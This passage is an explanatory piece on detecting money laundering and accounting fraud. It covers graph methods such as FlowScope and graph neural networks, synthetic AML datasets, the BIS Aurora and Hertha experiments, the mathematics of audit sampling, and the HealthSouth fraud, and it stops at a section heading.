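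FinCEN also wants to make it easier for institutions to use artificial intelligence in these programmes. Better software could help most by flagging fewer innocent customers, who account for nearly all the alerts in the example. A bank would still have to review some of the customers the software cleared, to check that it wasn't also clearing guilty ones.

Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) expresses doubt that the proposal would change much in practice, because the proposal keeps the basic structure of the existing requirements. That doubt is reasonable, since banks have spent many years building their systems and habits around examiners' criticism and may wait to see how examiners behave before filing fewer reports.

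The public had until 9 June to comment. The other banking regulators proposed matching rules in April without the Federal Reserve, which proposed its own version in July. FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. National Law Review reported that institutions would have 12 months to comply after FinCEN issued a final version, so the new requirements are unlikely to bind banks before late 2027.

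## Tracing linked transactions across accounts and banks

A rule that adds up one customer's deposits can miss money that a launderer spreads across many customers. Suppose twelve people each deposit $4,000 and send it to the same company. Neither the individual deposits nor the company's $48,000 of income is unusual. The bank has to connect the twelve people to see that they may be acting together.

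Analysts trace linked transactions with a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each account is a point, and each payment is an arrow from payer to recipient, marked with its amount and date. By following the arrows, an analyst can add up payments that belong together even if they involve different customers.

### Working out which accounts belong together

The analyst first needs to know which accounts have the same owner. Matching records that belong to one person or group is called entity resolution. Software usually puts names, addresses and dates into a standard form, compares records that share a detail such as a postcode, and scores how well each pair matches. It merges the pairs that score above a threshold.

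In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a now common method for scoring whether two records belong to the same person. It gives more weight to matches that are less likely to happen by chance. Each matching detail adds log(m/u) to the score, where m is the chance that the detail matches if the records belong to the same person, and u is the chance that it matches if they belong to different people. If m = 0.98 and u = 0.015 for birth year, a match is about 65 times as likely for the same person as for different people. A shared mobile number is much stronger evidence, though relatives may share one.

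Large banks will make some false matches even with good evidence. A million customer records form about 500 billion pairs. If one in 20 million pairs of strangers shares a surname and date of birth, about 25,000 pairs will match by coincidence. When a bank merges two people by mistake, it attributes each person's payments to the other, so an innocent customer can appear to be part of a laundering chain. Requiring stronger evidence for a match prevents some of these errors but leaves more of a launderer's accounts unconnected.

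Even perfect matching would not show who controls an account. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, point out that a launderer may control accounts through shell companies, and that banks can struggle to identify the real owner. A money mule, who passes on money for a launderer, is a separate person, so matching names and addresses will not connect ten mules to each other, though their payments might.

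### Patterns in the graph

Altman and colleagues use eight laundering patterns from an earlier simulator, AMLSim. In a fan-out, one account sends money to at least two others. In a fan-in, at least two accounts send money to one. In a scatter-gather, one account sends money to several middle accounts, which then send it to a single account. In a gather-scatter, one account receives many payments and then sends many out. Money can also return to where it started, in a cycle, or pass through several layers of accounts.

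Smurfing often produces a fan-in, but so does a landlord collecting rent from several tenants. An employer's payroll is a fan-out, and if the staff all shop at the same supermarket, their wages form a scatter-gather. An analyst must therefore also look at how much money passes through the middle accounts and how quickly.

In this invented example, three people each send $3,000 to each of four others. Within two days, each of the four sends $4,400 to each of two companies.

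| Accounts | Received by each | Sent by each |
|---|---|---|
| Three senders | – | $12,000 |
| Four middle accounts | $9,000 | $8,800 |
| Two companies | $17,600 | – |

No payment exceeds $4,400, and no account sends or receives as much as $18,000, the limit in Carla's example. If the middle accounts are at four different banks, each bank has a customer who received $9,000 and spent $8,800, as many households do in an expensive month.

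The graph shows that all four people received money from the same three senders and passed on 98 percent of it to the same two companies. This is unusual but doesn't prove laundering, because four builders could produce the same figures if they worked for the same three clients and bought materials from the same two suppliers.

### Searching for a dense flow

*FlowScope* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that searches for this kind of flow. The program assumes that launderers move a lot of money through each account, because they have a limited number of accounts, and that they leave little in the middle accounts, because a bank might freeze it.

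The program gives each group of accounts a score. For each middle account, let f be the smaller of two amounts, what it receives from the group's senders and what it sends to the group's recipients, and let q be the larger. With one middle layer, the score is

g = [sum of f − λ(q − f) over the middle accounts] / number of accounts in the group.

The difference q − f is money that stays in the account or moves to or from someone outside the group. The constant λ sets the penalty for it, and the researchers used λ = 4. In the example, each middle account has f = $8,800 and q = $9,000, so it contributes 8,800 − 4 × 200 = 8,000. The four contribute 32,000 in total, and dividing by nine accounts gives a score of about 3,556.

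Nora, a freelancer, also receives $3,000 from each of the three senders. She pays $1,500 to one of the companies and spends the rest elsewhere. Her f is $1,500 and her q is $9,000, so she contributes 1,500 − 4 × 7,500 = −28,500. Adding her to the group lowers its score to 350.

A bank has far too many accounts to score every possible group, so the program starts with all of them and removes one at a time:

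1. Give each sender and recipient a weight equal to the money it exchanges with the group, and each middle account a weight of f − λq/(1 + λ).
2. Remove the account with the lowest weight.
3. Recalculate the weights of the accounts it dealt with, and the group's score.
4. Repeat until no senders, no middle accounts or no recipients remain.
5. Return the group that had the highest score along the way.

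Nora's weight is 1,500 − 0.8 × 9,000 = −5,700, while each of the other middle accounts has a weight of 1,600. The program removes Nora first, and the score rises from 350 to 3,556. It then removes one of the four remaining middle accounts, and the score falls to 3,000. Further removals never bring the score above 3,556, so the program returns the original nine accounts.

Li and colleagues tested FlowScope on about 44 million transfers from one week at a Chinese bank, after adding invented laundering schemes to the data. When a scheme used seven senders, five middle accounts and three recipients, FlowScope found the accounts with high accuracy once the scheme moved $76 million. The next best method needed $122 million. In a much smaller set of Czech bank data, FlowScope needed $240,000.

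These tests favour FlowScope, because the researchers balanced the money entering and leaving the invented middle accounts, which matches an assumption built into FlowScope. The bank's data also contained one real laundering case, with four senders, twelve middle accounts and two recipients, and FlowScope was the only method to identify exactly those accounts. This is better evidence, but it is a single case, and one of its middle accounts handled about 452 million yuan. It provides little evidence about whether FlowScope would find a few people moving $9,000 each.

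FlowScope users must also specify how many layers of accounts to look for. Li and colleagues suggest trying each number up to a maximum. But *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023) describes real flows with branches of different lengths, where searching for each number of layers separately found only part of the network or missed it entirely. Legitimate businesses can also cause false positives, since a payroll company, like an account used for laundering, passes on nearly everything it receives.

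### Training a graph neural network

Instead of giving a program a formula for suspicious flows, researchers can train one on transactions that they have labelled as laundering or legitimate. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that judges a payment partly by the accounts and payments around it:

1. Represent each account and payment as a list of numbers. A payment's list includes its amount, time, currency and type.
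2. For each payment, combine the payer's numbers with the payment's numbers to make a message for the recipient. Make another message in the opposite direction.
3. Update each account's numbers using its incoming and outgoing messages.
4. Repeat the last two steps, so that information travels further through the graph.
5. Estimate the probability that a payment is laundering from its own numbers and those of the two accounts.

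During training, a computer compares these estimates with the labels and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. In the invented example, one round of messages can give the model the amounts a middle account receives and sends ($9,000 and $8,800) and the number of accounts that send money to each company (four). A second round can carry that number back to the middle accounts.

Banks rarely release real transactions, and nobody knows how many laundering payments banks have missed. Altman and colleagues, most of them at IBM, therefore built a simulator called AMLworld, in which people and companies earn, spend and transfer money through many banks. Some are criminals, and the simulator labels the transactions that move their illicit money. The published datasets range from about 5 million to 180 million transactions, according to *BlazingAML* (2026). The largest dataset has two versions, one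 with more crime and one with less, in which about one transaction in 807 and one in 1,750 respectively are laundering.

Researchers judge a model by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of laundering that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) compares published results on the IBM data. Amatriciana, a 2025 graph neural network that accounts for payment timing, had a precision of 0.809 and a recall of 0.715, for an F1 of 0.760. In a million transactions that included 1,000 laundering payments, it would find 715 of them and wrongly flag about 169 other transactions.

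*TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder synthetic dataset with 3 million transactions and detailed customer profiles. The paper compares five graph neural networks with XGBoost, a widely used model based on decision trees, which in this test evaluated each payment by itself. None of these models used the customer profiles.

| Synthetic dataset | F1, graph neural networks | F1, XGBoost on single payments |
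|---|---|---|
| SAML-D | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.19 |
| AMLSim | 0.49 to 0.80 | 0.92 |
| AMLworld (IBM) | 0.45 to 0.71 | 0.40 |
| TransXion | 0.42 to 0.49 | 0.24 |

Chen and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately. If the two were equal, an F1 of 0.49 would mean that the best model on TransXion missed about half the laundering and that about half of its flags were wrong.

On three of the four datasets, every graph neural network did better than XGBoost, which supports looking at connected payments together. The exception is AMLSim, where a model can find nearly all of the laundering one payment at a time, probably because the simulator made illicit payments look different from ordinary ones, a difference real launderers try to avoid. The type of data also seems to matter more than the choice of network, since the same five models score above 0.9 on one dataset and below 0.5 on another.

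### What synthetic labels cannot establish

The labels in a synthetic dataset are complete because the simulator created the laundering. Researchers can use them to test which of two models finds more of that laundering, but not whether real launderers behave the same way. Chen and colleagues argue that many datasets repeat the same few patterns, so a model can score well by learning to recognise them.

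They tested this by changing only the laundering transactions in AMLworld. An automated program edited these payments and learned which changes made a detection model less likely to flag them. The F1 of one graph neural network fell from 0.64 to 0.50. When the program was trained against a tree-based model instead, the same network's F1 fell to 0.48, so the changes did not work only against the model used in training.

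The researchers created the laundering in TransXion with this method, so the low scores there are partly deliberate. They also checked that the dataset resembles real payment networks in several ways, such as having a few very active accounts and many quiet ones. But a dataset can have those features and still contain unrealistic laundering. TransXion is good evidence that high scores on older datasets are fragile, but weaker evidence of how a model would perform at a bank.

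Synthetic labels also can't show how many innocent customers a model would flag in practice. In the calculation for Amatriciana, the model wrongly flags only about one in 5,900 legitimate payments. If unusual behavior by real customers made these errors ten times as common, precision would fall from 81 to 30 percent, even if the model found just as much laundering.

Finally, AMLworld's labels rely on information that no bank has. A simulated criminal may launder money by paying employees or buying supplies, and the simulator labels these payments as laundering because it tracks where the money came from. A real bank may be unable to tell them from ordinary payments. The bank's own labels mostly record which customers it reported or investigated, so a model trained on them could repeat the bank's past mistakes.

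### Project Aurora and Project Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has run two experiments with synthetic data on how much banks could gain by combining their information. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 institutions in six countries. The simulated laundering included smurfing, in which launderers deposited cash in amounts below the reporting threshold and then moved it through one or more layers of accounts.

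Each institution found at most 25 percent of the launderers when it applied fixed rules to its own data. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many from the same data. A graph neural network found about 80 percent when payments from all six countries were combined in one graph. Protecting the data with encryption and random noise reduced that to about 75 percent.

The BIS describes this as a threefold improvement with 80 percent fewer false positives, but the comparison changes both the method and the data. Replacing rules with machine learning at least doubled the share of launderers found, even without pooled data. Pooling the data then raised that share from somewhat more than 50 percent to 75 or 80 percent, a large gain but closer to one and a half times than three.

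The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a later experiment with the Bank of England, provides a fairer comparison because it used machine learning throughout. Its data covered one year and included 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. The project tested whether the operator of a payment system, which carries transfers between banks, could help the banks find illicit accounts. Each of eight simulated banks had full information on its own customers. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the accounts, but it could follow money from one bank to another. The operator gave the banks a risk score for each account, which they added to their own models.

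| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the operator's help, the banks found about 12 percent more illicit accounts, raising the share they found by five percentage points. For patterns absent from the models' training data, the improvement was about 26 percent. Each method flagged 1 percent of accounts, roughly the share that were illicit, so precision was close to recall. Even with the operator's scores, about half the flags were wrong.

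The projects differ partly because of what each bank knew on its own. Aurora gave each institution little more than basic payment data, which made information from other institutions especially valuable. Hertha's banks also had customer details and data on payments made by other methods, such as cash. Hertha's operator helped most with fan-ins, fan-outs and gather-scatters that involved many accounts, and much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed several payment methods. A bank worried about smurfing therefore has more to gain than the average figure suggests.

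Hertha also found that a model trained without labels identified only 6 percent of illicit accounts from the payment data, compared with 39 percent for one trained with labels. The model trained without labels searched for anything unusual, and most unusual accounts are innocent. Hertha did not test FlowScope, which also works without labels but searches for one specific kind of flow, so the low figure may not apply to it.

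### Limits on sharing customers' data

To find a few launderers in a pooled graph, banks have to examine the payments of millions of innocent people. Those payments can reveal a person's religion, health or politics. A false positive could also do more damage in a shared system, because several banks might close the same customer's accounts.

The Netherlands went furthest toward routinely pooling transaction data across banks. In 2020, five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to analyse their business customers' payments together, with names replaced by codes. The government later proposed a law to let banks jointly monitor all transactions over 100 euros. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority objected that this would be mass surveillance. In 2024, after the European Union adopted stricter conditions for sharing, the banks decided to end the joint monitoring in its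 existing form.

The EU Regulation that sets the test for linked transactions also sets those conditions. It will let institutions form partnerships to share information, including transaction details, but mainly about customers who present a higher risk or whose risk they cannot judge without more information. The institutions must assess the effect on privacy before they start, and each must reach its own conclusion about a customer.

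Singapore also limits sharing to information about suspicious customers. Its central bank launched a platform called COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. A bank may share a customer's information only if several warning signs together reach a set threshold. At launch, the platform covered three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons programmes.

These limits protect most customers, but they make it harder to find a network whose members all look ordinary. In the example with four middle accounts, no bank would have a reason to share anything, because the pattern is visible only after somebody combines the banks' data. Selective sharing works better once one bank has a lead. If a teller became suspicious of one middle account, that bank could ask the others about the senders and companies the account dealt with, and the investigation could spread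 from there.

Hertha's approach is a possible compromise, because the operator already handles the payments and the banks receive only risk scores. But it would still mean analysing everyone's transfers, and the project did not examine whether that would be legal.

### Computing on protected data

Researchers have also tried to analyse the whole graph without revealing it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Aurora first tried to encrypt everything this way, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. It then encrypted only identifying details, such as account numbers, and added random noise to the payment data. The noise makes it harder to recognise a person from their payments, but it can also hide useful details. In the example, an error of a few hundred dollars would obscure the $200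 that each middle account kept.

With federated learning, banks don't share payment data. Each bank trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central computer, which combines them into a common model. A bank can then learn from laundering at other banks, but it can't follow a payment after the money leaves. In Aurora, the fully federated version cut false positives by 40 percent compared with fixed rules, about the same as when each bank used machine learning on its own. It tended to miss the links between launderers at different institutions.

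Two papers from October 2026 work on these problems using the IBM data. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* divides the banks into 4 to 32 groups and compares several ways of sharing information between them, including federated training that ignores payments between groups. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* runs a graph neural network on encrypted transactions and measures the delay.

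The BIS Innovation Hub acknowledges that the encrypted data is not anonymous, because anyone with the key can recover the identities. Someone eventually has to recover them, since a bank can't question or report a customer it can't identify. Any shared system therefore needs rules about who holds the key and how strong the evidence must be before they use it.

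## What audit sampling can and cannot find

Bank software can screen every payment the bank handles, but an auditor usually has time to check only a small part of a company's ledger against invoices, contracts and bank statements. How the auditor chooses what to examine determines whether someone can hide a large false figure by splitting it into many small entries.

### Choosing the entries

Audits of US public companies follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use a version of the international standard ISA 530. Ireland's version, for example, is *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the audit regulator IAASA. Both standards leave the choice of method largely to the auditor's judgement.

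With a cut-off, the auditor examines every entry above a certain amount. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any entry that is too important to risk missing in a sample. These may include entries in which an error could reach the tolerable misstatement, the largest error one account can contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong.

When an auditor tests only the entries above a cut-off value, the results apply only to those entries. IAASA gives the example of an account in which a fifth of the entries hold 90 percent of the value. An auditor who tests only that fifth needs other evidence about the remaining 10 percent of the value, unless she considers it immaterial.

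To learn about the whole ledger, the auditor can take a random sample of entries, in which a $50 entry is as likely to be selected as a $50,000 one. In monetary unit sampling, she instead selects individual dollars at random and examines the entries that contain them, so a $5,000 entry is five times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 entry. IAASA says this method directs more effort to large entries and can reduce the sample size.

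Auditors may also pick entries haphazardly, without a structured technique. IAASA warns them to avoid conscious bias, such as passing over documents that are hard to find. Nobody can calculate the chance that a haphazard sample will include a false entry, because each entry's chance of being picked is unknown.

### The chance of selecting a false entry

Suppose a ledger contains 100,000 entries worth $100 million, of which $2 million is false, and the auditor makes 60 random selections. Let f be the chance that one selection lands on a false entry. All 60 miss with probability (1 − f)⁶⁰, so the chance of at least one hit is

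P = 1 − (1 − f)⁶⁰.

In monetary unit sampling, f is the share of dollars that are false, here 0.02. The chance that a sample of 60 includes a false entry is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent, however many entries the $2 million is split into. In a random sample of entries, f is the share of entries that are false, which is 0.00001 if there is one false entry and 0.004 if there are 400.

The table compares these methods with a cut-off that covers every entry above $5,000.

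| False entries | All entries above $5,000 | 60 random entries | 60 random dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of $2,000,000 | 100% | 0.06% | 70% |
| 400 of $5,000 | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| 2,000 of $1,000 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 4,000 of $500 | 0% | 91% | 70% |

Splitting a false entry into amounts below the cut-off completely hides it from a test that selects only entries above the cut-off, but not from random selection. Splitting doesn't change the chance that monetary unit sampling will select part of the false amount. It makes a random sample of entries more likely to include a false one, because there are more false entries.

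A random sample of entries is very unlikely to include a single large false entry, which a cut-off always catches. An auditor can cover both cases by examining every entry above a high cut-off and sampling the rest. The $5,000 cut-off in the table requires much more work than it appears to, since nearly 20,000 entries in a $100 million ledger could exceed it. Examining only the 60 largest entries would still catch the $2 million one, because the ledger can contain at most 50 entries of that size.

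The 70 percent figure assumes that the auditor picks each dollar independently. She can instead pick a random starting point and take dollars at fixed intervals. For 60 selections from $100 million, the interval would be about $1.67 million. A single $2 million entry is larger than that, so she would always select it. If the $2 million were split into 400 entries of $5,000 scattered at random through the ledger, her chance of selecting at least one would still be about 70 percent. IAASA tells auditors to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the ledger, because a match could make the sample repeatedly miss the same kind of entry.

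### How large a sample is enough

Sixty selections miss the $2 million about 30 percent of the time. The PCAOB uses a sample of 60 in an example about testing a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. If the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent and finds no failures in 60 cases, she may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If the control did fail 5 percent of the time, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

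She would need 149 selections to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry if false entries make up 2 percent of the dollars. The sample size depends mostly on the tolerable misstatement as a share of the total, and hardly at all on the number of entries in the ledger. If the ledger grew to $200 million and the tolerable misstatement stayed at $2 million, she would need 299.

An auditor doesn't always need a 95 percent chance from the sample alone, because she also has other evidence. The PCAOB describes a model for deciding how much risk the sample may carry:

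TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP).

TD is the acceptable risk that the sample misses a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount. AR is the acceptable risk for the audit as a whole, and IR is the risk that such a misstatement arises in the first place. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests, such as comparing this year's totals with last year's, miss it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, AR is 5 percent, IR is 100 percent, CR is 50 percent and AP is 30 percent, which makes TD about 33 percent. If the tolerable misstatement in the $100 million ledger were $2 million, 60 random dollars would be enough.

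This calculation is weak because the same people can defeat several safeguards at once. Senior managers who invent entries can order staff to bypass the controls and can choose figures that make this year's totals look normal beside last year's. CR and AP are then both close to 100 percent, so the risk of missing the $2 million is 30 percent, the risk from the sample alone, instead of the intended 5 percent.

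### False entries that look genuine

Selecting a false entry helps only if the auditor recognises it. Let q be the chance that she does. If her verdicts are independent, the chance of finding the fraud is

P = 1 − (1 − f × q)⁶⁰.

With f = 0.02 and q = 0.1, this is about 11 percent, down from 70.

The auditor's verdicts may not be independent, as with a series of similar deposits, if for instance one skilled forger produced all the supporting invoices. If she would recognise either all of the forgeries or none, the chance of finding one falls to 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent, and a larger sample would hardly help. With 300 selections, the chance would be 45 percent if her verdicts were independent, but just under 10 percent if they always agreed. Raising q to 0.5 and keeping the sample at 60 would give 45 and 35 percent respectively. An auditor who suspects forgery should therefore put more effort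 into each entry, such as by asking the supplier about an invoice or going to see the equipment it describes.

The PCAOB calls the possibility of such failures nonsampling risk. It acknowledges in its standard that an auditor who does not recognise misstatements in the documents could miss them "even if he were to examine all items". But it also says that good planning, supervision and conduct can make this risk negligible, and it assumes in its model that they do. That assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes by the auditor's staff, but optimistic when the company's managers forge documents to deceive them. An amended version of the standard's paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.

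Sampling the ledger also can't reveal what the company left out of it. An unpaid bill that nobody recorded adds no dollars to the ledger for the auditor to select. The PCAOB suggests looking for these bills in other records, such as the payments the company made after year-end.

### The HealthSouth fraud

HealthSouth, a US company, ran about 1,600 rehabilitation, surgery and diagnostic centres. A 14-month investigation for its board found that employees had made more than $2.7 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries over nearly seven years (Aguilar, 2004, *HealthSouth Report Finds $2.7B in Fraudulent Accounting Entries*).

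The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*, the criminal charge against one of the company's chief financial officers, describes how this worked. When earnings fell short of stock analysts' forecasts, senior officers told the accounting staff to make up the difference, which the staff did with false entries. The staff called themselves "the family", the shortfall "the hole" and the false entries "the dirt".

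HealthSouth's staff inflated revenue mostly by reducing a deduction from it, rather than by inventing sales. The deduction, known as contractual adjustments, was an estimate of the difference between what HealthSouth billed and what insurers would pay. Wang, Lin and Ju (2009), in *Healthsouth Corporation*, explain that such estimates leave a limited paper trail and are harder to check than other revenue entries. The staff also avoided the system's automatic checks by typing in the false figures by hand after the computer had completed its monthly reports. For 2001, the company reported $434 million of income before taxes and minority interests, but the true figure was $9 million.

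Extra revenue needs a matching entry elsewhere, so the staff also invented assets. According to the charge, they increased inventory by different amounts at different centres, because identical increases might have made the auditors suspicious. They also knew that the auditors questioned additions to property, plant and equipment above a certain threshold, so they kept the false additions at each centre below it.

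News accounts and teaching materials often put this threshold at $5,000, but the charge does not give a figure. *"Gate Keeper" Failures Analyzed Under the Fraud Triangle*, a set of conference slides from HCCA, an association of health-care compliance staff, reports that two employees made about 1,500 false entries overnight when HealthSouth missed expectations by $7.5 million in the second quarter of 1996. That is an average of $5,000 each, but it doesn't show that $5,000 was the limit. If no entry could exceed that amount, all of them would have had to be almost exactly $5,000, which doesn't fit well with the staff's practice of varying the figures.

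By the middle of 2002, HealthSouth had overstated its property, plant and equipment by about $1 billion. If the threshold was $5,000, this took at least 200,000 additions. Spread evenly over 1,600 centres, that is 125 at each over several years. Splitting was therefore much easier to hide than it would have been in a company with one office.

The $1 billion was about a third of all the property, plant and equipment that HealthSouth reported. If an auditor had selected 60 dollars at random from that total, the chance of selecting none of the false ones would have been (2/3)⁶⁰, or less than one in 30 billion. If she had a 10 percent chance of recognising each false addition she examined, and her verdicts were independent, she would have had an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If the forgeries were so alike that she would have recognised either all of them or none, the chance would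 have been 10 percent.

Auditors often test only the additions made during the year, for which the false share may have been different. The charge doesn't establish whether HealthSouth's auditor, Ernst & Young, tested any additions below the threshold. But with a third of the account false, a random sample would almost certainly have included false additions, however small they were. The staff would then have had to produce a convincing document for each false addition in the sample.

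The executives had some idea of what auditors would look for. Smith and William Owens, who became controller and later chief financial officer, had both worked for Ernst & Young, according to HCCA. The slides also list an unchanged audit approach among the failures that let the fraud continue, and a cut-off is easiest to stay below when it is the same every year.

### The warnings

Diana Henze ran the process that combined the company's accounts each quarter. She testified to the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2003 that earnings jumped in 1998 after colleagues asked her to reopen the books for more entries. They asked three or four times in one quarter, when the figures should hardly have changed. In spring 1999 she saw net income rise by $60 million, according to HCCA.

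Henze could see the total before and after the changes, so she became suspicious without examining any invoices. In November 1999 she complained to Kelly Cullison, the compliance director, and told her how to find the entries. Cullison found large amounts, which suggests that the staff did not keep every false entry small, but she had no access to the documents behind them. She passed the complaint to her supervisor, who later told her that he had resolved it.

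A House committee later obtained a memo indicating that someone had warned Ernst & Young about HealthSouth's accounting around the end of 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Cites Warnings on HealthSouth*.

Michael Vines, a bookkeeper who had worked on fixed assets until May 2002, gave a more specific warning. That summer he emailed Ernst & Young, alleging that the company was recording ordinary expenses as assets, which makes profits look higher, and he named the accounts. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004) contains sworn testimony from James Lamphron, the partner in charge of the audit, about what happened next.

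Lamphron received the email on 1 July and consulted a colleague at his firm. The next day he told HealthSouth about it, but he could reach only Weston Smith, who was taking part in the fraud. Ernst & Young let the company investigate first and then tested entries from the three accounts that Vines had named, using lists that HealthSouth supplied. Lamphron did not contact Vines beforehand because he thought the email was detailed enough. He found nothing wrong and reported this to the chairman of the board's audit committee.

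At the hearing, James Greenwood, chairman of the House subcommittee on oversight and investigations, suggested that it might have been better not to tip off the client. Lamphron answered that auditing standards told him to report such an allegation to managers above the level where the problem had arisen. That rule works badly when the most senior managers are involved. The auditors also depended on the company for the lists they tested. ISA 530 requires auditors to obtain evidence that the list they sample from is complete, because even a perfect random sample can't include an entry that somebody has removed. Greenwood's staff believed that two of the three lists had no entries from the business unit Vines had mainly worked on. Lamphron disputed this, and his colleague Wayne Dunn, who had kept only some of the documents, could not settle it.

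### How the fraud came to light

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their company's financial statements, with criminal penalties for lying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed*, Owens later testified that Smith told him on 5 August that he could not sign and was quitting. But Smith signed the certification that HealthSouth filed on 14 August.

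On 27 August, HealthSouth announced that a change in Medicare billing would cut its earnings by $175 million a year, and its shares lost half their value within days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, opened an investigation. In 2003 the FBI recorded Owens's conversations with the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, over two days and then raided the headquarters, according to The Vindicator's *Accountant*. The SEC filed its case on 19 March, and the board dismissed Ernst & Young at the end of the month.

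Fifteen executives, including every former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted a sixteenth. Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of all the criminal charges over it. HCCA reports a later civil verdict against him of $2.88 billion.

### Ernst & Young's reply

Lamphron told the House subcommittee that the conspirators had targeted his firm with fake and altered documents and repeated lies. He had gone back through the audit papers for "that one string" that would have unravelled the fraud and had not found it. He believed that if the auditors had asked for another document, HealthSouth would have forged that one too. He also said that the company had strong internal controls, but that its entire senior management had worked together to get around them.

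Lamphron was in effect arguing that q in the formula was very low, and the guilty pleas support what he said about the deception. But according to the charge, the people involved kept additions small so that the auditors would not question them. They would have had little reason to do this if they could always produce a convincing document. Examining more of the small additions would at least have forced them to forge more documents, giving them more chances to make a mistake or alarm a colleague.

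Lamphron also couldn't know what further requests would have produced. In November 2003 he had not seen the company's records of the fraud, and he said most of his knowledge of it came from the press. The board's investigators reached no conclusion on whether anyone should have discovered the fraud earlier, and they did not assess Ernst & Young's work, partly because they did not have its audit papers.

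The auditors also relied heavily on Scrushy's word. Lamphron testified at Scrushy's trial that Scrushy had signed a letter guaranteeing the 2001 accounts. "If he wouldn't sign that letter, I wouldn't have signed off on the audit," Lamphron said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Talks at Scrushy Trial* (2005). Such a letter makes a manager answerable if the accounts are false, but it is weak evidence that they are true, since a manager who would falsify accounts would probably also sign the letter.

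The small additions to property and equipment explain only part of what Ernst & Young missed. HealthSouth had also overstated its cash by more than $300 million. An auditor can check a company's cash balance by asking its bank directly, no matter how many entries the company used to record it.

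## Adding up small misstatements and testing whole ledgers

An auditor who recognises a false entry may find it too small to matter by itself. If she dismissed every such misstatement, a company could overstate its profit by any amount, provided each one was small enough. Auditing standards therefore require her to list the misstatements she finds and judge them together. Software also lets her search every entry in a ledger for signs of fraud, instead of relying only on a sample.

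### Keeping a running total

The main rule for US public companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, requires auditors to accumulate the misstatements they find, except "clearly trivial" ones, and decide whether those misstatements are material individually or in combination. The international standard, ISA 450, takes the same approach.

Her list must include her best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts she tested, which may be much larger than the errors she found. Suppose she tests $5 million of a $100 million account and finds that the tested portion is overstated by $20,000, or 0.4 percent. By simple proportion, she would list $400,000 for the whole account.

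Suppose materiality is $2 million and the misstatements an auditor has listed add up to $1.8 million. She has probably missed some errors, which could push the total past $2 million, so she must do more work or have the company's managers correct the accounts.

Managers can increase the net misstatement by correcting only some errors. Suppose one error overstates profit by $900,000 and another understates it by $800,000, for a net overstatement of $100,000. If the managers correct only the second, reported profit rises and the net overstatement grows to $900,000. The PCAOB treats this kind of selective correction as a form of bias.

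Managers can also show bias through estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. An estimate within a reasonable range ordinarily isn't a misstatement, even if the auditor would have chosen a different figure, so she doesn't add it to her list. Suppose ten reasonable estimates each raise profit by $300,000 compared with her own best figures. Together they add $3 million, which is more than materiality. If honest estimates were independent and equally likely to raise or lower profit, all ten would raise it only about once in 1,000 times. The auditor must consider whether such a pattern indicates bias, and whether any bias and the listed misstatements together make the accounts materially wrong.

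Under the exception for clearly trivial misstatements, the auditor may choose an amount below which she doesn't list them. If she chooses $100,000, she would leave 21 misstatements of $99,000 each off the list, even though they total nearly $2.1 million.

The standard addresses this by requiring the auditor to set the amount low enough that misstatements below it would not be material even in combination, allowing for those she hasn't detected. But she has to choose the amount before she knows how many small misstatements there are. Once she stops recording them, she also loses the evidence that would show she set it too high. Keeping a rough total of the small ones would solve much of this problem with little extra work.

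A misstatement must be trivial in its nature and circumstances as well as its size. Even a small misstatement may point to a wider problem if a senior manager is involved. This requirement helps only if the auditor realises that somebody made the entry deliberately. A clerk who mistakenly records a $4,000 repair as new equipment leaves the same entry as one who does it to inflate profit.

### Small misstatements made on purpose

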